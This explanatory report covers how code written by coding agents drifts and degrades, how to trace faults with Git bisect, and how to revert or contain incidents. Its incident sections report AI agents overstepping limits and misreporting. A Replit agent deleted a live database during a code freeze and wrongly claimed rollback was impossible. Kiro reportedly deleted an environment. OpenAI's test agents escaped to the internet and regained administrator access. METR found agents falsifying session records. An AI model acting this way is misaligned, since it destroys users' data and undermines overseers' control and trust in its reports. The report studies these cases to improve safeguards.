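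Storey describes a team of students whose project stalled in its eighth week, when simple changes began to break things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together.

Some experimental evidence suggests that agents contribute to this. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), 54 people built a variant of tic-tac-toe, either with an agent that edited their code or with a chatbot that only gave general help with syntax. The agent's users did better on the first task but understood their code less well. When everyone had to extend their program without an agent, those who had used one earlier did no better than the others, although people preferred the agent. The study covered only a small game built in one session, so it can't show what happens to a team over a year.

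Storey lists several warning signs, such as newcomers who take a long time to become useful or a system that only one person understands. Changes with unexpected results are the easiest sign to measure. Before an agent makes a small change to a module, an engineer can write down what they expect to happen, including which tests will fail, and then compare the prediction with the result. Over several months, the share of correct predictions gives a rough measure of how well the team knows its code. This measure covers only the modules and people the team tests, and a correct prediction about one change doesn't prove that someone understands the design.

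### What happens to agents' code after it merges

Several studies have followed agents' code after the merge to see whether it causes more work. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked lines in 182 open-source projects for about a year. Later changes replaced agents' lines about as often as people's but repaired them at a 49% higher rate. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. A larger share of agent code in one month was also associated with more repair work in the next, including repairs by people. The extra burden was greater in projects that merged more changes without review, though the six project characteristics analyzed explained only 6% of the differences between projects.

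Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, show how much such results depend on the method. They analysed 854,139 lines from 215 projects in 88 ways. Code from agents that people supervise closely, mostly GitHub's Copilot, lasted longer than human code in nearly all of these analyses. Code from Devin, which works with less supervision, changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses when they treated every line as independent, but in only three when they allowed for lines in the same project often changing together. They also found that the higher repair rate depends on how researchers decide which changes are repairs. Xia and Miller had checked 100 of their labels by hand and found close agreement, so the question remains open.

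How long code lasts is a weak measure of drift. For example, a duplicate permission check can survive for years because nobody knows it exists.

Other evidence is more reassuring. *Not All Agents Are Equal* found that agents' changes needed no more follow-up work per line than people's, and concluded that "the feared debt has not materialized" on its measures. Reverts also stayed flat at the company with the "2×" mandate.

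The best controlled test is *Echoes of AI* by Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. New developers were then randomly assigned the resulting programs and had to extend them without AI. They took about as long and produced code of similar quality whether or not the first developer had used AI. This is good evidence that AI assistance doesn't automatically make code hard for others to take over. But the experiment took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common, and each program was handed over only once, whereas drift builds up over many changes.

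*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on sequences of three tasks. Each agent did the later tasks twice, once on code that developers had written and once on its own earlier work. The agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own work. The disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code passed all the tests for earlier tasks and hadn't already solved the next one. Faults left over from earlier tasks therefore did more harm than poor structure. The agents never saw those tests, so a company that runs its full test suite on every change should inherit fewer such faults. A sequence of three small tasks is also too short to show what happens after 200.

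### A weekly routine

The shop can combine these measures into a weekly routine. The times are rough guesses for its six engineers:

| Step | What happens | People's time |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with the baselines | Software measures duplication, erosion, skipped tests and outdated specifications in today's code, last week's and the version from the start of the quarter | 15 minutes |
| Search for duplicates | Software lists the new functions most similar to existing ones, and an engineer decides which to merge | 45 minutes |
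| Check dependency rules | Tests enforce the rules on every change, and an engineer looks at any exceptions added that week | 15 minutes |
| Test the tests | A tool plants 30 faults in payment, permission and recently changed code, and an engineer looks at those that the tests missed | 45 minutes |
| Explain a module | One engineer explains code that they didn't write to a colleague | 2 hours for two people |

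This takes four of the team's 60 weekly review hours. Testing the 30 planted faults also takes ten hours of machine time, at 20 minutes per test run. *TestJack* (2026) sensibly recommends testing a sample when the tests are slow.

The team should change the quarterly baseline only after someone has examined the growth and recorded why it is acceptable. Updating it automatically hides the drift the comparison is meant to find. When the measuring tool changes, the team has to remeasure the old version of the code with the new tool, or an update to the tool could look like a change in the code.

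An engineer should decide which duplicates to merge, because two similar functions may differ for a good reason. For example, one permission check may let staff see every invoice, while another limits customers to their own. An agent that merges the two could let everyone see all the invoices.

For the explanation, the team can choose the module that agents have changed most since anyone last explained it. The engineer first makes a prediction about a small change, and an agent then makes that change in a throwaway copy of the code. An agent can help find the relevant files, but Storey warns against letting AI write the explanations, because the team then appears to understand code that it doesn't. Storey's *Cognitive Tours* (2026) presents a tool for saving such explanations as guided paths through the code. AI suggests stops and checks for outdated ones, but people decide what matters.

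### Whether cheap rewriting makes drift matter less

If an agent can rewrite a messy module overnight, a team might reasonably stop worrying about mess. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) goes further, arguing that people should review the specification instead of the code, because the specification is the lasting product and the code is "disposable and regenerable".

This argument works fairly well for duplicates and complexity, where agents can do much of the cleaning. But cheap cleaning is also a reason to clean sooner, as *Strategic Technical Debt* (2026) concludes from an economic model. Leaving the mess may cost money even if only agents read the code. In SlopCodeBench, the average cost of a round more than doubled between the first and the last, though larger programs may explain part of the increase. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* found that AI reviews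 of lower-quality code tended to use more tokens, but did not establish that the quality was the cause.

Weakened tests, outdated specifications and lost understanding matter more when code is easy to rewrite, because they determine whether a rewrite is safe. Suppose a manager has to approve large refunds at the shop, but the rule exists only in the code. An agent that rewrites the refund module from its specification will leave the rule out, and no test will fail. Handing the problem to another agent may not help. One developer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) described giving bugs to AI because "people cannot understand the code", then relying on tests to confirm the repair. Before a rewrite, the shop should plant faults in the old module and run the tests. If the tests miss many of the faults, passing them won't show that the new module does the same job.

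## Tracing a fault and undoing it

Some faults will get past every check and reach customers. Suppose that at two o'clock on a Thursday, a customer of the online shop reports seeing a stranger's purchases on the order-history page. The page worked on Monday of the previous week, and about 1,000 changes have merged since.

Failures of this kind seem to be common. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a report suggesting that four in five organisations have had outages because of AI code. This is weak evidence of how risky such code is, since most large organisations have also had outages from human-written code. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) covers a survey that found coding agents had moved the main bottleneck to debugging, understanding and maintaining code. Undo, the company behind the survey,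 sells tools for finding the causes of faults.

### The first hour

The engineers can stop the harm before they know its cause. If the order-history page has an off switch, they use it, and otherwise they take the page offline. They also pause merges and releases, because each new change is one more to search through and may build on the fault. Fifteen changes merge in a typical hour at the shop. At Anthropic's peak in September 2026, an hour's delay would have added more than 1,200 changes.

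Next, they pause the agents working on that part of the shop. Otherwise several agents may try to repair the page at once and overwrite each other's fixes, as Carlini's sixteen agents did. One person takes charge of the response and assigns the repair to a single engineer or agent.

If an agent's own commands may have caused the harm, the team cancels the agent's credentials and copies its logs before deleting its machine, because the machine may hold the only evidence.

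Some engineers want agents to handle these steps. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) discusses an essay by Boris Tane, who argues that agents can already do most of this work and should call a person only when they are stuck. Tane has started a company based on that idea. Hochstein points out that agents are themselves extremely complex software. A cautious team could let an agent collect evidence, search the history and switch features off, since a person can easily switch them back on. A person would still approve any deletion or restoration of data.

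### Finding the change by halving

With about ten tests, Git's bisect command can find which of 1,000 changes introduced a fault. Reading all 1,000 changes, at 150 lines each and 400 lines an hour, would take 375 hours.

An engineer gives Git a "good" version from before the fault and a "bad" version that has it. Git then checks out the version halfway between them. If that version fails the test, the fault came from the older half of the changes, and if it passes, from the newer half. Each test halves the number of changes that could be responsible, so ten tests narrow 1,000 changes to one.

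The number of tests needed to find the faulty change is the base-2 logarithm of the number of changes, rounded up. Thirty times as many changes require only five more tests, so running more agents hardly lengthens the search.

Git can also run the search automatically with a script that builds and tests each version. The shop's script would log in as two customers, one right after the other, and check whether the second sees the first one's orders. Git's manual recommends keeping the script outside the repository so that moving between versions can't affect it. At six minutes per version, the search takes an hour. If three machines test the quarter points at the same time, each round leaves a quarter of the suspects, and the search takes half an hour.

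Some versions may not build, and the script can make Git skip them. But if it skips a version right next to the faulty change, the search can't determine which of the two introduced the fault. This would happen more often in a system like Cursor's, which allows broken commits. Git's "first-parent" option helps by treating each merged branch as one step and ignoring the commits inside it. The search then ends at a pull request, which may still contain several commits to check.

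Testing the middle version is the best strategy only if every change is equally likely to be at fault. *BISCEPTER* (Gao, Wüst et al., 2026) collected 8,172 bug reports from the compiler GCC, the Linux kernel and the database MariaDB. On average across the three projects, half of the faulty changes were in the newest 0.69% of the history when someone reported the bug. Its tool uses a project's past bugs to choose which version to test next, and needed 26% fewer tests than ordinary bisection. The shop would probably save less, because it already knows that last Monday's version worked. The data also include only bugs whose report discussions named the faulty change, so they may over-represent recent faults that were easy to trace.

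### When the test is unreliable

Bisection assumes that every version before the faulty change passes the test and every later one fails. A flaky test sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to the code. If it fails on a good version, Git discards the newer half of the remaining changes, including the faulty one, and never goes back to them.

Suppose the shop's test fails 5% of the time on good versions, and the faulty change is among the newest. Nearly all ten tests then run on good versions, so the chance of at least one false failure is about 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%.

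Repeating each failed test helps, but Henderson, Dorward and colleagues report in *Flake Aware Culprit Finding* (2023) that at Google, accuracy levelled off while the computing required kept rising with each repeat. Their method instead tracks the probability that each suspect change caused the failure. Suppose there are four equally likely suspects and the test fails falsely 10% of the time. If the test fails on the code with only the first two changes applied, there is a 9% chance that the third or fourth change is the cause. A second failure reduces that to 1%. If the second run passes instead, the first two changes are ruled out, because the method assumes that a faulty version never passes.

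Other faults appear only some of the time, so a faulty version can pass a test. If a fault shows up in 10% of runs, an engineer needs 29 passes in a row to be 95% sure that a version doesn't have it. *Taking Time Out of TOCTOU* (2026) describes a failure in crun, a program that runs containers, that appeared in 13 of 2,000 runs. Finding its cause among 67 commits with 95% accuracy would take at least 1,584 runs on average. Making the failure appear in about a quarter of runs reduced that minimum to 37.

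It therefore helps to make a rare fault more frequent before searching for it, for example by putting the program under heavier load. V8's *Flake bisect* describes a similar approach for Google's JavaScript engine. The tool first repeats the test until it has recorded enough failures, and stops if it can't get enough. It then goes back through older versions in growing steps until it finds one without failures, and bisects from there. For teams that don't know how often a test used to fail, *Git Bayesect* (hauntsaninja, 2026) presents a version of bisect that works with changes in the failure rate.

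### When two harmless changes fail together

The shop's fault has two causes. Last Tuesday, agent 17 sped up the site by adding a cache, which keeps each finished page for a minute, filed under its web address. This was safe because the address of the order-history page included the customer's number. Yesterday, agent 22 removed that number to protect customers' privacy. Every customer's order-history page now has the same address, so the server can show one customer's page to the next person who opens theirs within that minute.

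| Version | Does a customer see a stranger's orders? |
|---|---|
| Neither change | No |
| Agent 17's cache only | No |
| Agent 22's new address only | No |
| Both changes | Yes |

Bisect identifies agent 22's change as the source of the fault because the fault first appears when that change merges. If agent 17's change had merged second, bisect would have identified that one instead. Hall (2026) points out in *AI agent collisions* that such semantic conflicts are older than coding agents.

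Reverting agent 22's change would stop the leak, but the cache would still expose any other private page that has the same address for every user. A manager who counted faults per agent would also blame agent 22, which was improving privacy.

To find the other change, the engineers can run bisect again and have the script add agent 22's change to each older version before testing it. Git's manual describes this method for applying a temporary fix. The first version to fail is then the one that introduced agent 17's cache. The second run takes only about another hour, but it works only if agent 22's change can be applied to the older code.

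### Why a revert gets harder with time

A revert is a new commit that applies the opposite of an earlier one. An hour after agent 17's change merged, reverting it would have been easy. Since then, other agents have built on the cache:

| Later change | What happens if the team reverts only the cache |
|---|---|
| Agent 31 uses the cache for search results | The program no longer compiles |
| Agent 8 shows staff how often agent 31's code uses stored results | It fails too, although it never uses the cache directly |
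| Agent 12 edits the cache's settings | Git reports a textual conflict |
| Agent 26 removes an older store of product pages that the cache made unnecessary | Everything compiles, but product pages become slow and may overload the database |

The compiler and Git would catch the first three problems but not the last one, because agent 26's change only removed code and contains no reference to the cache. An engineer could find the connection in the original request, if the shop's attribution records include that request.

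The team could safely undo everything by reverting the changes from newest to oldest, but it would lose four pieces of useful work along with the cache. If one in 100 later changes builds on the cache, about eight now do, and others may build on those.

Agents may also have adapted to the fault without reporting it. Suppose a function returns prices in cents when it should return dollars, and three agents each divide the result by 100 in their own code. Correcting the function would make all three prices 100 times too small. Before undoing a fault, the engineers should search for the code that uses the faulty function and check whether that code compensates for the fault.

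A fast-moving company may want its CI system to revert faulty changes before others can build on them. *SafeRevert* examines how much evidence such a system needs. On 25,137 breaking changes at Google, its method recommended reverting about twice as many as the baseline did, while meeting the researchers' safety standard. A mistaken revert removes good code, so automatic reverts make the most sense within minutes of a merge.

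### Four ways to limit or undo a fault

| Method | When it helps most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off a feature flag | The feature is new and has a switch | Other code may by now depend on the feature |
| Stop a gradual release | The fault shows up early, among few customers | Those customers already have the faulty version |
| Revert the change | The change is recent and little depends on it | Later work may break |
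| Repair it with a new change | Much other code depends on the faulty part | The fault continues until someone understands and repairs it |

If agent 17 gave the shop's cache a flag, the best solution is probably to switch the cache off and then repair it so that it stores a separate page for each customer. The Claude Code team also combines flags with gradual release. Flags need their own tests, because perhaps nobody has run the current program with the flag off. Ten independent flags allow 1,024 combinations, far more than most teams test.

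An agent can write an urgent repair in minutes, but the repair needs more care than usual because the team has just learned that its tests miss this kind of fault. Someone should first write a test that fails on the faulty version, then check that it passes on the repaired one.

Gradual release works poorly against faults that depend on scale. The shop's leak happens only when two customers open the page within the same minute. If the shop tries a change on 1% of its customers, there are only about one ten-thousandth as many pairs of customers who could trigger the leak. A leak that would happen 1,000 times a day across all customers would happen about once in ten days during the trial.

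A fault can also go unnoticed for a long time until the right conditions trigger it. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a Microsoft outage in November 2026 caused by a fix released in July. The fix could make servers lock up under a certain kind of load, and it ran worldwide for more than three months before that happened. Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with the outage. At the shop's pace, more than 7,000 other changes would have merged on top of the fix in three months.

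### What reverting code cannot bring back

Git can restore any committed code but can't undo what the code did while it was running. After the page is fixed, the shop still has to find out who saw whose orders and tell the customers affected.

Deleted data can be restored only if a copy exists. If the shop makes a backup at midnight and an agent deletes the orders at three in the afternoon, the backup is missing 15 hours of orders. The shop may be able to recover some of them from payment records. Reverting code can cause new problems if the faulty version saved data in a format that the older version can't read.

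Sent emails and payments are harder to take back. The shop can apologise for a wrong email or ask for its money back, but customers may already have read the email or spent the money. If an agent publishes a password, deleting it from the code doesn't remove it from the Git history or from other copies of the repository. The shop has to replace the password and check whether anyone used it.

A delay can make some of these actions reversible. The shop could mark accounts as deleted and erase them only after 30 days, or hold bulk emails for an hour. It should also keep backups under credentials that no agent has, and practise restoring them.

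### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of an app that the software investor Jason Lemkin was building. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, but this was only an instruction, and the agent still had permission to change live data. The case involved one agent, so it can't show what happens when many work together.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin wrote in posts reproduced by LatestLY that the rollback did work. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually and thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the options. According to Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, a rollback reverses database changes.

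Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollbacks and a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation matters most, because it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. After a failure, trying to restore a backup into a separate copy is safer than relying on the agent's account of what can be recovered.

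### The disputed outage at Amazon

Press reports in 2026 blamed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, for an Amazon outage the previous December. The Financial Times had reported that Kiro decided to delete and re-create the environment it was working on, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. The outage lasted 13 hours, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

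The Decoder adds that the tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers didn't need the usual approval from a second person. The Financial Times described two such events.

Amazon rejects much of this. It says a person caused the December event by setting up access controls incorrectly, and that the same mistake could have happened with any tool or by hand. According to Amazon, the event affected one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions, and no customers asked about it. The company calls the report of a second event affecting its cloud business "entirely false". It did make peer review mandatory for access to live systems after the December event.

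The two explanations for the December outage are compatible. An agent may have chosen a destructive action, and the wrong permissions may have let it proceed. Either way, a second approval might have prevented the outage. As in the Replit case, the reports concern an agent acting for its user, not a group of agents whose changes conflicted. Engadget also mentions a more serious 15-hour outage that October, which Amazon blamed on a bug in its automation software.

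### OpenAI's restart in July 2026

The many agents in OpenAI's July 2026 incidents were working on separate cybersecurity tests, not editing a shared codebase. The incidents are still useful for judging how to respond when agents cause harm, because OpenAI restarted the tests before it understood what had gone wrong.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a test run whose agents were using such a board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

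In early July, the agents' activity took down a shared internal service. OpenAI took it offline, revoked credentials and fixed the weaknesses it had found. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had built a new message board and got back onto the internet. The attack on Hugging Face followed within days. On 19 July, agents running a different model regained administrator access with keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI stopped the tests after another alert that day and later rebuilt the affected systems.

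OpenAI now says that some early signals should have led to a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI ran monitors on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. The company believes its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but this is its own estimate, made with hindsight.

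The accounts also differ on the agents' motives. OpenAI emphasises their attempts to look up answers, while METR found an interest in scoring. METR didn't examine OpenAI's response, and OpenAI could redact METR's report. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the session records it evaluated.

OpenAI has since clarified who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The shop could adopt the same rule. Before a restart, it should check for accounts, scheduled jobs and files that the stopped agents left behind.

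### When there is no single change to undo

Detailed public accounts of failures caused by several agents on one codebase are still rare. One comes from 37signals, which makes the project-management program Basecamp. Pipeline Mag's *37signals' Basecamp 5 Passed Every Pull Request Review, Then Broke* (2026) reports that the company let designers build features with AI agents. Each pull request passed review, but together the changes wrecked Basecamp's architecture, and programmers had to repair it by hand.

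The article is AI-generated and relies on a podcast interview with David Heinemeier Hansson, one of the company's owners, so its details are uncertain. Hansson thinks better models will solve the problem. Critics quoted in the article say nobody was responsible for the system as a whole, which would also explain why separate reviews didn't catch the problem.

Bisect can't find the cause of such a failure, because no single change turned a good design into a bad one. An engineer could search for the first version that broke a particular dependency rule, but that would explain only one part of the damage. Reverting everything would also remove features customers want. The remaining choices are to repair the design in place, as 37signals did, or to return to an older version and re-add the features one at a time.
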